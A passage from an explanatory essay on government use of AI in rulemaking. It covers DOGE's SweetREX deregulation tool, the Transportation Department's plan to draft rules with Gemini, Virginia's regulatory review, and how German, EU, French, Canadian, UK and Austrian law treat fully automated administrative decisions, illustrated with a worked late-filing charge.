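3. The results go into a spreadsheet with one row per section. A column headed "Statutorily Required" contains YES or NO, and the explanation beside it cites a provision if the system found one.
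4. Policy staff choose AGREE, DISAGREE or EXCLUDE for each row. If a section stays, they also review the individual clauses that the system wants to remove.
5. They recommend a procedure. A notice of proposed rulemaking invites comments first, while a direct final rule is a quicker route for changes that nobody is likely to oppose. An interim final rule takes effect at once and invites comments afterwards.
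6. The legal team uploads the spreadsheet. The software writes a marked-up regulation, a notice of proposed rulemaking and a direct final rule, all at the same time. Lawyers edit the documents and send them to the White House office that reviews regulations.
7. After the public has commented, the software groups the comments by argument. Staff select the arguments they want in the final rule, and the software emails them a draft within minutes.

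In the slides, DOGE claimed a time saving of 93%. FedScoop reports that the estimate for analysing and reviewing more than 100,000 comments was roughly 36 hours of human work without the tool and 2.4 hours with it. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the 36-hour figure was far too low, because reviewing comments often took weeks even on hurried rules. Reading 100,000 comments in 36 hours would leave one person 1.3 seconds for each. The real saving could be larger than DOGE claimed, but such a large error in the 36-hour figure leaves little reason to trust the 2.4-hour figure.

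The question in step 3 is also the wrong one for finding unlawful rules, because a statute can authorise a rule without requiring it, and authorisation is enough for a legal basis. The Food Act in the café example does not require a limit of 8 degrees, so the correct answer to "Statutorily Required" would be NO, even though the limit is lawful. The tool may not have applied the question strictly. One sample explanation for keeping a section cites a provision "authorizing" it, which suggests that permission was sometimes enough.

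The system received only the statutes that each regulation lists as its authority. If an incomplete or outdated list omitted the provision that supported a section, the system would not have received that provision. A NO, like any report of a missing legal basis, is therefore harder to check than a YES.

### Nine criteria, three of them about policy

DOGE took the criteria from *Loper Bright* and from Executive Order 14219, in which President Trump told agencies to find regulations to rescind. The criteria mix several kinds of question.

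| Criterion for deletion | Kind of question | What a reader needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No clear basis in the best reading of the statute | Legal authority | The statute and court rulings on it |
| 2. Serious constitutional concerns, or possibly beyond federal power | Legal authority | The constitution and court rulings |
| 3. Congress handed over legislative power without a clear guiding principle | Legal authority | The statute and court rulings |
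| 4. A major social, political or economic issue without clear authorisation | Legal authority, with a judgment about what is major | The statute, court rulings and evidence of the rule's effects |
| 5. Costs to private parties appear to outweigh public benefits | Policy | Data on costs and benefits |
| 6. Unjustified harm to national interests such as innovation | Policy | Economic data and a view of the national interest |
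| 7. Undue burdens on small or private businesses | Policy | Data on businesses and a view of what is undue |
| 8. Merely repeats the statute | Drafting | The two texts side by side |
| 9. Uses racial classifications or treats people differently by race | Legal limit on what a rule may do | The regulation, its purpose and equality law |

The documents describe criteria 5 to 7 as matters of high-level policy, and citing a statute cannot prove or disprove them. Congress may have decided that a costly safety rule was worth having. An official who disagrees is making a political choice, which a new administration can make within the statute if it gives good reasons. Presenting that choice in the same spreadsheet as a finding about legal authority makes it harder to see who made it.

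The model also had little evidence for such judgments. The slide on its inputs lists statutory text and no data on costs, accidents or businesses. According to another slide, there would be a basic economic analysis, with a more complex one to follow in a month or so. A model without such data could weigh a rule's costs against its benefits only by using the wording of the law and what it had learned in training.

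Outsiders cannot check the instructions either. The government withheld the contents of a slide titled "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance" under an exemption for internal deliberations. A person familiar with the documents told FedScoop that language models tend to produce the outcome their users prefer, so instructions with a deregulatory aim would lead to more recommendations to rescind. A reader would need the full instructions to know how strong that effect was.

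### Deletion as the default

The guide for reviewers opens by calling the proposed eliminations "the default case". A reviewer who agrees to delete a section selects AGREE and, apart from a few administrative columns, is finished with it. A reviewer who wants to keep the section must select DISAGREE and write about three to four sentences on why it is essential to the agency's core mission, its statutory obligations or the integrity of the programme. The reviewer must then go through the section again for clauses to remove.

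Reviewers have to write about one sentence to delete a section that the tool recommended keeping, but three to four to keep one that it recommended deleting. The same is true of individual clauses. For 200 sections, overriding the tool would therefore take about 200 sentences if reviewers were deleting them and 600 to 800 if they were keeping them.

Supporters can defend a default of this kind. A regulation restricts what people may do, so an agency that wants to keep one should be able to say why. An administration that promised voters fewer rules may also reasonably expect those who want to keep a rule to argue for it. But an agency must also justify a repeal publicly, and the reviewer's explanation goes into the draft documents. If the reviewer writes only one sentence, the software would have to supply most of the agency's reasons for the repeal.

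In the guide's example of a partial deletion, the tool appears to mark for removal a civil penalty for processors who knowingly sell more than their allocation of sugar. The penalty is three times the market value of the sugar. Removing the clause changes little if the statute contains the same penalty, but otherwise processors could exceed their limits without paying it. A reviewer who selects AGREE has to know whether the statute contains the penalty, but the guide does not require them to record this.

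The slides nevertheless say that agency policy and legal teams "Make All The Decisions". Formally, they would, since a reviewer could reverse any row of the spreadsheet and lawyers had to edit the drafts. The spreadsheet also had columns for the responsible reviewers' email addresses and for sign-off by the policy and legal teams, but the guide says the AI application does not refer to these columns. The guide describes no mechanism to stop the software from drafting a repeal before anyone had signed off on it.

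SweetREX therefore comes close to satisfying the three rules as governments usually word them. It cites provisions, imposes no fines and records a reviewer for each section. The rules don't cover which answer is the form's default, or how much extra work an official must do to choose the other.

### What became of the 50% target

DOGE aimed to eliminate half of all federal regulations by 20 January 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration. Agencies were to finish their own lists by 1 September 2025, and DOGE would then combine them into one list of about 100,000 rules. The Washington Post's report, excerpted in Public Citizen's *WaPo*, describes a presentation dated 1 July 2025 in which the automated tool would do most of the selection, "with some staff feedback". If agency teams were going to decide each rule on its merits, DOGE could not have known in July that half would be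 eliminated.

By then the tool had produced decisions on 1,083 sections of HUD's regulations in under two weeks, or more than 100 per working day, according to Thubron's summary of the same report. One HUD employee said the tool had made several errors, flagging various regulations as based on a misunderstanding of the law when the tool had misread complicated legal language. Nobody has published an error rate, so it is unclear how common such errors were. They are dangerous because a confident but false finding that a rule lacks authority would look like a reason to select AGREE.

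According to the presentation, the tool had also written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A White House spokesman responded that the work was at an early stage and that no single plan had been approved.

The deadline has passed, and later accounts report no cut close to that size. FedScoop's source could not tell from the documents or from the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, whether HUD had written or rescinded any rule on SweetREX's recommendation. HUD did not answer FedScoop's questions, and its public inventory of AI uses does not list the tool. Officials described SweetREX as still in development in August 2025, according to Skerry's *Trump’s AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process*. Skerry writes for Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes unrestricted use of AI in rulemaking.

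DOGE did apply a similar method to grants at another agency. Ascher (2026) reports in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* that staff there adopted ChatGPT's classifications wholesale and that a federal court ruled the cancellations unconstitutional.

### The Transportation Department's plan

SweetREX was mainly for removing rules, but the Department of Transportation wants to use AI to write them. ProPublica reported in January 2026, based on department records and interviews with six staff members, that the department had shown more than 100 employees the month before how its version of Gemini could draft regulations. The presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work and staff could do the rest.

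At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, set a target of 30 days to take a rule from an idea to a complete draft ready for White House review. He thought this possible because staff should need no more than 20 minutes to get a draft from Gemini. He called the department the "point of the spear" and the first agency fully able to draft rules with AI.

According to the meeting notes, Zerzan also said the department did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one. "We want good enough," he said, and added, "We're flooding the zone." His remarks suggest that the department would use the time AI saves to produce more rules, whereas the argument about backlogs is that a ministry can use AI to clear routine work and spend the time saved on the hard rules.

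At the demonstration, the presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed keywords into Gemini, which produced something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the part people have to obey. Staff also remembered the presenter describing most of the preambles to the department's rules as "word salad" that Gemini could easily write. But an agency uses the preamble to explain its reasons for a rule, and courts read it to decide whether those reasons are adequate.

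Three people who were there said the presenter showed little concern about hallucinations, because staff would catch them. One employee took this to mean that their job would be "to proofread this machine product". Another called the plan "wildly irresponsible". Staff pointed out that rule writers need to know the subject as well as statutes and case law, and that mistakes in the department's rules can injure or kill people. Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules.

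Calo's answer about interns applies only if enough experienced people remain to correct them. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, net, since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. Losses like these make the promised speed more attractive, but they also leave fewer people who would notice that a draft had omitted a pipeline hazard.

ProPublica found that the department had already used AI to draft a then-unpublished Federal Aviation Administration rule. Two senior technology officials elsewhere in the administration doubted that the department was ahead of everyone else, and one called the claim "very much a marketing thing".

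The department has since created more work that such a tool could do. Its April 2026 procedures require an agency that makes a significant new regulation to identify at least ten existing burdens to revoke, according to National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement*. They also require a cost-benefit analysis or a reasoned explanation of why a rule does not need one. An office that drafted a rule in 20 minutes would still have to find those ten burdens and justify any repeal.

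Some officials at the US Department of Transportation want to reduce human involvement further. Ankur Saini, a technology chief in the department, said in May 2026 that for some uses he saw no option "but for the human to get out of the loop". He was discussing vehicle safety checks. One of the department's agencies handles about 500,000 of these a year, and Saini proposed that AI agents start with low-risk tasks such as requesting documents, according to FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*. His reason, that a human will always be the limiting factor, would also apply to drafting rules, though he was not discussing that.

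Other agencies have moved in the same direction, mostly with less ambitious tools. Several use or test AI to sort public comments, according to a Bloomberg Law report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. The Treasury has reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft the documents. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) predicts that agencies will keep using language models under later administrations.

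The public cannot tell which rules these tools have written. Bridget Dooling, an administrative law scholar at Ohio State University, points out that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings and that readers may not detect it in the text (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). She adds that agencies already used contractors to write rules without naming them, so AI worsens an old problem. Dooling accepts that AI can legitimately help, but thinks people should keep making the policy decisions. The secrecy also weakens the supporters' case, because nobody can compare AI-drafted rules with others unless agencies label them.

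### Virginia's review

Virginia's AI review is based on a better legal question than HUD's spreadsheet was. In July 2025 Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered an AI review of all the state's regulations and guidance documents. The tool was to flag regulations that contradict their statute, repeat something or could be simpler, according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (2025).

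Vulcan put the state's regulations, statutes and case law into one database. AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, link each regulation to the statute that authorises it and look for overlaps. They also determine whether the legislature wrote a requirement into the statute or left it to the agency. Another program checks for changes in the law and updates the database.

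This design separates a rule's legal basis from the decision whether to keep the rule, which SweetREX's column mixed together. If the Food Act leaves the temperature limit to the minister, Vulcan's method should show that the limit rests on a delegated power, and the state can then decide whether to keep it. The $300 fine is an even easier case, because a reviewer can compare the two provisions and see the error in a minute.

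In an article in Reason, Jones calls the tool neutral and "an administrative lawyer in a box". It may be neutral about what a particular statute means, but the review was announced as a search for rules to cut or shorten, with no mention of rules that a statute requires but an agency never made. Checking for those missing rules too would turn up some reasons to add rules.

Before the state began using AI, Virginia's agencies had streamlined 26.8% of their regulatory requirements and cut 47.9% of the words in their guidance documents. The state estimated the saving at more than $1.2 billion a year, according to Route Fifty's *Virginia looks to AI to ‘supercharge’ streamlining regulatory requirements* (2025). An adviser to Vulcan told Reason that officials did this by going through the code line by line, so the results are evidence that a government can review its rulebook without AI. But the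 work took about three years, and a state's rulebook is smaller than the federal one.

The governor's office expected AI to help the few agencies still short of a 25% cut and to find further savings elsewhere. No measured results of the AI review appear to have been published. To judge it, outsiders would need to know how many contradictions the tool flagged, how many lawyers confirmed, and what the agencies changed as a result. Staff had already reviewed the code by hand, so Virginia could also check whether the tool finds the problems they found and how many they missed.

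McQue reported that the US Department of Education uses Vulcan's tools, but Jones denied this in a comment under the article.

### What newer models change

The errors at HUD and the incomplete notice at the Transportation Department came from 2025 models, and much stronger ones are now available. A current model would probably misread fewer statutes and would be unlikely to leave out the text of a regulation. It could also search far more law for a missing legal basis, if the agency gave it access. Objections based on the poor quality of the 2025 drafts are therefore much weaker now, although nobody has published a repeat of the HUD review with a newer model.

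Coglianese doubts that language models can supply the policy judgment needed to make law effective and fair. Even if a future model could, someone would still have to decide what a rule should achieve, for example by choosing between lower costs for builders and safer homes for tenants. A better model also would not change a form that calls for four sentences to keep a rule and one to delete it. It might strengthen the form's push towards deletion, because a busy reviewer would find fewer reasons to object to well-written explanations.

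Coglianese suggests testing trained people and language models by asking both to find the errors and inconsistencies in draft legislation, then comparing the results. Agencies could do the same with old regulations whose legal basis courts have ruled on, and publish how often each group was right.

Small governments may not wait for such tests. Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people in Georgia, had no building standards for data centres when its manager, Lee Spell, began to hear talk of one being built. He found regulations proposed in another Georgia county and used ChatGPT in his drafting, according to Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026). The supporters' case is most persuasive here, because a city of that size is unlikely to have a drafting office and might otherwise have had no standards at all. Calo's worry that models trained on existing laws will repeat the choices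 of earlier lawmakers also applies. Spell also asked ChatGPT to reword an email so that it would not sound as if the city had broken the law.

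## The view that clear rules can be applied automatically

Writing a rule means choosing what it should achieve, but applying it can be as simple as comparing two dates. Many lawyers and officials therefore reject a blanket ban on machine decisions. They accept that a person should decide cases that need judgment, but they say that having an official approve each decision only adds delay when the rule requires no judgment.

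Traffic lights are the standard German example of automated administrative decisions. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, a survey of the country's law on such decisions, explain that German lawyers class a red light as an administrative order to everyone at the junction. Algorithms also set speed limits on some German motorways in real time. Read literally, a rule that only people may take administrative decisions would require an official to approve every change of the lights.

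### The case against a blanket ban

Two people who break the same rule in the same way should get the same result. Officials will differ, because some are stricter than others and all of them get tired, but a program applies the same conditions to the same facts every time. In 2023 Daniela Kluckert, then a junior minister in Germany's digital ministry, went further and said AI could make faster and more objective decisions than people, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Bundesrat kippt KI-Vorstoß*. Her claim is easier to defend for a program that compares dates than for a system trained on past decisions, which can repeat the prejudices of the officials who made them.

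Automation also saves staff time. If an agency handles 40,000 late tax returns a year and each takes ten minutes, the work occupies about four officials full time. Austria's government argued that its reform would speed up mass procedures and so leave staff more time for complex cases, according to APA-OTS's *Verfassungsausschuss beschließt umfassende Verwaltungsreform* (2026). Germany's interior ministry expects a planned reform of administrative procedure to save €226 million a year, and perhaps €460 million in the long run, according to Presse Augsburg's *BMI plant Genehmigungsfiktion nach drei Monaten*. But the bill would also treat many permits as granted if an agency had not decided within three months, so the figures do not show what automation alone would save.

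Some automated decisions help people who would never have applied. Austria already pays family allowance and refunds some income tax without an application. According to the notes to its new law, published by Parlament Österreich, such procedures can make state benefits easier to obtain. A rule that an official must first consider each application does not help a parent who never applies because she has not heard of the allowance.

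Traceability is a much stronger argument for programs with fixed rules than for AI in general. An official may write one line of reasons and leave the rest unwritten, but a rule-based program can record every condition it applied, the data it used and the provision behind each step. Some logic programs print these grounds with the answer. Misbah Khan, a Green member of the Bundestag, opposed the 2023 proposal to allow algorithmic decisions partly because a person refused housing benefit must be able to understand why. A rule-based program can meet that demand if the agency discloses the record. A language model can also write an explanation, but that explanation is itself generated text and may not describe how the model reached its answer.

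### A late-filing charge in legal text and in code

Rules as code makes it possible to see which parts of a law are clear enough for this. Suppose a statute contains the following section:

1. A trader must file an annual return within 30 days after the end of the financial year.
2. A trader who files late must pay €100, plus €10 for each full week of delay, up to €500 in total.
3. No charge is payable if the trader had a reasonable excuse.

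A programmer could write the first two subsections as conditions:

```
due_date = year_end + 30 days

if filed_on is on or before due_date:
    charge = 0
else:
    full_weeks = whole weeks from due_date to filed_on
    charge = the smaller of 500 and (100 + 10 × full_weeks)
```

The program can do the following without human help. A trader's financial year ends on 31 December 2026, so the program adds 30 days and gets a deadline of 30 January 2027. She files on 20 February, which is 21 days late, or three full weeks, so the charge is €130. The notice can show both dates, the calculation and the subsection. After 40 weeks the charge reaches €500 and stops growing.

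The program cannot apply subsection 3 by itself. The programmer could add a line that sets the charge to zero if there was a reasonable excuse, but somebody would still have to enter whether there was one. Perhaps the trader was in hospital from 25 January to 10 February. That probably excuses the missed deadline, but she then took another ten days to file. An official would want to know how ill she still was and whether anyone else could have sent the return.

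The ministry could replace the phrase with a list of excuses that a program can apply, such as a hospital stay that includes the due date. But this would narrow the statute. A trader whose records hackers had locked would have to pay the charge because nobody had thought to list hacking, even if a court would have accepted her excuse.

It would be better for the program to calculate the charge and for an official to decide whenever a trader claims an excuse. German tax assessment already works roughly like this. According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, a return leaves the automatic procedure if a risk-management system detects a problem, tax staff pick it for a random check, or the taxpayer asks for a human in a special section of the form.

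Language models make a different division possible. Jersey LDO's *Artificial Intelligence and legislation* proposes what it calls a sandwich, in which a language model would guide the user to the right law, a logic-based program would ask the questions and work out the answer, and the model might then summarise the result. The office, which drafts Jersey's legislation, tested ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 and considered language models unreliable at applying provisions to facts, especially where the answer depended on a definition or a cross-reference. Current models are far better at this, and one could probably sort the traders' excuses and draft a sensible view on each. But whether ten days at home was too long is still a matter of judgment, even if the model's answer is a good one.

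### Where the law draws the line

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act sets the general test for fully automated decisions. The text in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* allows such a decision if a legal provision permits it and there is "weder ein Ermessen noch ein Beurteilungsspielraum" (neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation). The latter is room for an agency's own assessment, which courts review only in part. The café owner's fine under the Food Act would fail this test because inspectors *may* fine but don't have to. A late trader *must* pay the late-filing charge, so that charge would pass if a legal provision authorised automation.

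Few German agencies have used section 35a so far. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give two practical examples, vehicle registration and notices demanding the broadcasting fee. The authorisation for the fee notices, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, is a single sentence that repeats the discretion test.

The test does not clearly prevent a program from deciding whether a trader had a reasonable excuse. German legal theory distinguishes vague terms from discretion. Either the trader had a reasonable excuse or she did not, and a court can review the answer in full, so the official has no choice between lawful outcomes. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer make the same point about "prevailing public interest", a term they say algorithms cannot handle even though it leads to a decision without discretion. They add that nothing in the history of section 35a supports reading the ban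 broadly enough to cover such terms. The German tax code has a more useful test, which permits full automation "provided there is no reason for the individual case to be processed by officials". A claimed excuse is a good reason, but the test is weak because the agency itself usually judges whether a reason exists.

German agencies that automate a decision must also consider relevant facts that a person reports and the automatic procedure would miss. For the late-filing charge, the online form therefore needs a box for explanations, and a person, or at least software, has to read them.

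In EU law, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition in principle, and its SCHUFA ruling extended it to some credit scores. It has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions authorised by EU or national law that also contains suitable safeguards. Public bodies mostly need the last exception. Parliaments can therefore allow automated decisions by statute, and Article 22 does not require those decisions to be free of discretion. The article protects only individuals, so a company with the same late return could not rely on it.

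In 2018 a group of French senators challenged a law that let agencies base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. They argued that officials would be giving up their judgment, and that nobody could control a self-learning system. The Constitutional Council's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the law, but only because of its safeguards. The agency must state in its decision that it used an algorithm, and the person must be able to appeal to the administration, which may not rely on the algorithm alone when deciding the appeal. The agency must also understand the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled her case. From this the Council concluded that an agency may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

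The late-filing program easily meets these conditions. The ban on self-learning might not apply to a language model that stays unchanged after training, because it doesn't revise its rules while in use. But an agency that used one to reject excuses would still have to explain in detail how the model had treated a particular trader, which is likely to be harder.

Canada looks mainly at how much harm a decision could do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires an agency to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire, before it puts a system into use. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the score depends on effects on rights, health and economic interests, how long the effects last, whether they can be reversed, and the data. The score determines which of four impact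 levels applies. At Levels I and II, a system may decide without direct human involvement, but at Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision.

This can give the opposite result to the German test. A small grant that officials are free to give or refuse could be automated in Canada, but not under section 35a. A decision that ends a person's right to stay in the country would probably need a human in Canada, even if the statute left no choice. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the Canadian rules also cover systems that only support a decision. Amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

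The UK's rules on automated decisions have moved from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", as Erskine-Fox puts it in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, an organisation may generally take a significant decision without "meaningful human involvement" if it tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Ministers can make regulations, which Parliament has to approve, on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

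Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data such as health records. They matter for the late-filing charge because a trader who cites a hospital stay as the reason for filing late gives the agency health data.

| Law | Charge of €130, no excuse claimed | Trader says she was in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Allowed if a legal provision permits it | Wording may allow it, but the agency must consider what she reported |
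| EU, Article 22 GDPR | Allowed if a law authorises it and contains safeguards | Needs her explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest |
| France, law upheld in 2018 | Allowed, with notice and appeal | Not allowed solely by algorithm |
| Canada, directive | Probably Level I or II, so no human needed | Depends on the impact level |
| UK, 2025 Act | Allowed with the four safeguards | Needs her explicit consent or legal authority based on substantial public interest |

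### Austria and Bavaria go beyond clear rules

Until 2026 every formal decision by an Austrian agency needed a person's approval. On 23 September the National Council, the lower house, voted to change this, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). A new section 18a of the General Administrative Procedure Act allows agencies to issue written decisions fully automatically, using either a set of rules or AI. *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the government gave fee notices and general grants as examples.

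The responsible state secretary, Alexander Pröll, said that only mass decisions would qualify, in fields that the government would list in a regulation. He expressly excluded individual building permits, according to APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026). Agencies must test the systems, keep checking that the decisions are lawful, label automated decisions and be able to intervene at any time. But the Act also covers cases that involve discretion and allows fully automatic administrative penalties, according to Heute's *KI statt Beamte*, which partly cites the technology site heise. A later government could therefore add harder cases to the list without a new statute.

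The main safeguard is a right to object within two weeks, without giving reasons. An objection cancels the decision retroactively, and a person then has to make a new one. This is a strong remedy for anyone who uses it. The Green politician Süleyman Zorba complained that it is the only protection and that responsibility for errors remains unclear. Markus Tschank of the far-right FPÖ called the rule too vague and too far-reaching. Austria's business chamber, the WKÖ, supported it and wants simple, standardised procedures automated. In *AVG*, Kneidinger and Lohninger's comments on the draft, the digital-rights group epicenter.works also welcomed the idea of a legal framework but raised concerns.

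In early December 2026, Bavaria's parliament passed a law that in principle lets AI take discretionary decisions in all administrative procedures. The state's minister Florian Herrmann named grants, public contracts, the admission of stallholders to markets and simple building permits as the first sensible uses, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung. He argued that AI would base decisions on broader knowledge, and that courts overturn human decisions too. Johannes Becher of the Greens called the law a "blank cheque for AI". Horst Arnold of the Social Democrats predicted so many lawsuits that the paperwork would move to the courts.

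Not all the arguments for automating a clear rule apply to discretionary decisions, though Herrmann is right that officials make mistakes. Market organisers can refuse a stallholder for many lawful reasons, so there is no fixed list of conditions to print on the decision. Equal treatment is also harder to check when the system has weighed ten features of each application.

The federal interior ministry's draft is closer to the tax code. It would let agencies automate decisions, including with AI, without separate legal authorisation for each use, but only if nothing calls for an official to handle the individual case. Officials would still handle cases that require complex balancing, cases with serious effects on fundamental rights, and reasoned requests for a closer look. The draft does not specify how agencies must check their systems. The cabinet was due to discuss it in the week after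 2 December, according to *Bürokratieabbau*, an article on an investors' website that cites Reuters. Three years earlier, the Bundesrat, the chamber of the German states, had rejected a call to permit algorithmic decisions.

### Coding a rule means interpreting it

Even the late-filing program contains a legal decision that is not in the statute. The deadline, 30 January 2027, is a Saturday. Many legal systems move a weekend deadline to the next working day, which would be Monday 1 February. The trader's return of 20 February would then be 19 days late, or two full weeks, and she would owe €120. Under the line `year_end + 30 days`, she owes €130. If 5,000 traders filed on the same day, the programmer's choice would cost them a total of €50,000.

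Someone also has to decide what "file" means. A trader might press send at 23:58 on the last day, and the server might record the return at 00:03. She owes €100 if filing means receipt, but nothing if it means sending.

Officials also interpret statutes, but usually while looking at a particular case, and a colleague or court can interpret the statute differently in the next one. A programmer chooses one interpretation for all cases before any arise. If that interpretation is wrong, the program repeats the error in every case it affects, as happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent unlawful debt demands to hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. This is a serious objection to defending automation on the grounds that it treats people equally, because a program can treat everyone the same way and still treat them badly.

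The objection has a partial answer. The Constitutional Council's ruling requires the agency to define the rules and criteria in advance, and does not let it apply rules other than the law in force. The weekend question is therefore for whoever has the power to settle it. Parliament could answer it in the statute, or the ministry could do so in a regulation if the statute gives it that power. Otherwise the ministry can publish its reading as guidance, which a court may reject. A supplier's programmer should not decide alone in any of these cases, although this is easy to overlook when the decision is one line of code.

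Once someone with authority has made the choice, code has an advantage over officials deciding each case by hand. The ministry can publish the program with a note beside each line, and accountants can test it on unusual dates before anyone pays. If a court later rules that the deadline was Monday, the agency can rerun the old returns, find all 5,000 traders and refund them. If officials had made the decisions by hand, many of those traders would get refunds only if they complained.

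### Speeding fines and the ban on automatic penalties

Speed cameras show how applying clear rules automatically can conflict with the rule that AI may flag a breach but never impose a penalty. A camera photographs a car travelling at 68 km/h, after a deduction for measurement error, in a 50 km/h zone. Software reads the number plate, finds the registered keeper, looks up the fine for driving 18 km/h over the limit and prints a notice. If the notice takes effect without anyone checking it, a machine has imposed a penalty. If an official first approves it with a click, the agency has formally followed the rule, but the driver may be no better protected.

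The notice itself can be easy to trace to its legal basis. Germany's *Act on Regulatory Offences* (1987), published in English by Gesetze im Internet, requires a fine notice to state the time and place, the provisions applied and the evidence. A driver can check the notice more easily than most other decisions by public bodies, by comparing the photograph with the speed limit and the published table of fines.

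Still, even a speeding fine can require judgement. The same Act leaves the prosecution of regulatory offences to the authority's discretion, so an official may drop a case against a father who was driving an injured child to hospital. A table of standard fines narrows the discretion over the amount, but the official can still let someone off. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer call automation a borderline case when an agency has limited its own discretion through internal rules. The facts may also be in doubt, because the photograph may show the wrong driver or a car whose keeper sold it last week.

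Supporters of automation would therefore replace the flat ban with a narrower rule. A program could issue a penalty if a statute authorised it, the amount was small and fixed in advance, and the facts came from a measurement that the driver could inspect. An objection would suspend the penalty until a person had decided the case. Any case that depended on an excuse, or that could lead to the loss of a driving licence, would go to an official from the start.

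This would protect drivers who object, but many people pay a small fine because objecting is more trouble. If 1% of 100,000 notices are wrong and a quarter of those who receive a wrong one object, 750 people pay for something they did not do. The agency could find some of these errors by having staff check a random sample of undisputed notices, as the German tax offices do with returns.

The rule that a named human stays responsible would have to change as well. Austria's fully automated decisions will no longer carry the name of a responsible person, according to Heute. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 offers an alternative for social security benefits by letting a computer make the decision, provided that an officer is responsible for operating the computer.

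## The view that legal judgment must not pass to AI, even as advice

The strictest of the four views holds that officials must not let AI judge which problems need a law, whose interests it should favour or how to word it, even if a human approves the result. A speed camera makes no such judgments, because it applies a limit that someone else has chosen. People who hold this view can still accept AI that searches and compares texts, so how much AI use they would allow depends largely on where they think searching ends and judging begins.

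### How an adviser can set the agenda

In a presentation on AI in legislatures, Bresciani calls AI "assistive" if it only supports the people who decide, and "decision-making" if a legal norm formally authorises it to make binding decisions. By that definition, a system that wrote every bill would still be assistive if parliament voted on each one.

Critics of the label "advice" argue that an AI system can determine officials' options before the vote, even if officials approve every change. Suppose a ministry runs an AI system over its whole rulebook, and the system finds 300 regulatory gaps. The staff have time for 20, so the system passes on the 20 it ranks highest, each with three solutions and a draft of the one it recommends. The minister can reject any draft or pick a different solution. But nobody in the ministry has looked at the other 280 gaps, thought of a fourth solution, or asked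 whether the law should leave the matter alone.

Reviewing the drafts does little about this, because a reviewer can spot a bad clause but not a gap that nobody brought to her attention. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argues more broadly that people often cannot do the checking that oversight rules assign to them.

The people who build or commission the system may also influence it unintentionally. Rangone and Megale (2025), in *Risks Without Rights?*, warn that a developer's leaning for or against regulation can affect how a review algorithm works. They give the example of a program that counts the obligations in a rulebook but ignores provisions that remove or limit them. It would rate a food regulation that exempts small cafés as just as burdensome as one that exempts nobody. They also worry that an error could lead a government to repeal affirmative-action provisions as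 mere overlaps.

In their view, having AI write the first draft can also limit the decision-maker's own judgment, because drafting is partly a debate about alternatives. An official who writes the fridge rule herself has to ask whether it covers market stalls, and might phone somebody who runs one. If she receives a finished draft that leaves out stalls, she has less reason to call.

Another objection is that using AI in lawmaking is circular. Guenther argues in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* that the more governments use AI to perfect legislation and compliance, the more the regulation of AI itself depends on AI. For example, a ministry that asked a language model to find the gaps in its AI law would be relying on the model to identify gaps in the rules for language models.

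This explains how an adviser could shape the law, but not how much one does. A government could measure that by giving two groups of officials the same problem, one with an AI draft and one without, and comparing how much the proposed rules vary within each group. If they varied equally, the objection to AI drafts would be much weaker. The 280 missing gaps would need a different test, such as having staff read a random sample of them.

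### Zamboni's distinction between knowledge and judgment

Mauro Zamboni, a law professor at Stockholm University, distinguishes a legislature's epistemic functions from legislative judgment, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026). The epistemic functions are acquiring, organising, analysing, comparing and communicating knowledge. Legislative judgment means determining the future direction of the law, balancing competing public interests, justifying the choice in public and taking responsibility for it. Zamboni thinks AI can greatly strengthen the epistemic functions, but that judgment should stay with the institutions that have democratic authority to legislate.

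He is therefore less strict than someone who rejects all AI advice. But he judges each use of AI by the function it performs, so a human signature at the end does not by itself make the use acceptable. The test gives different results for finding a contradiction, ranking gaps and drafting a solution.

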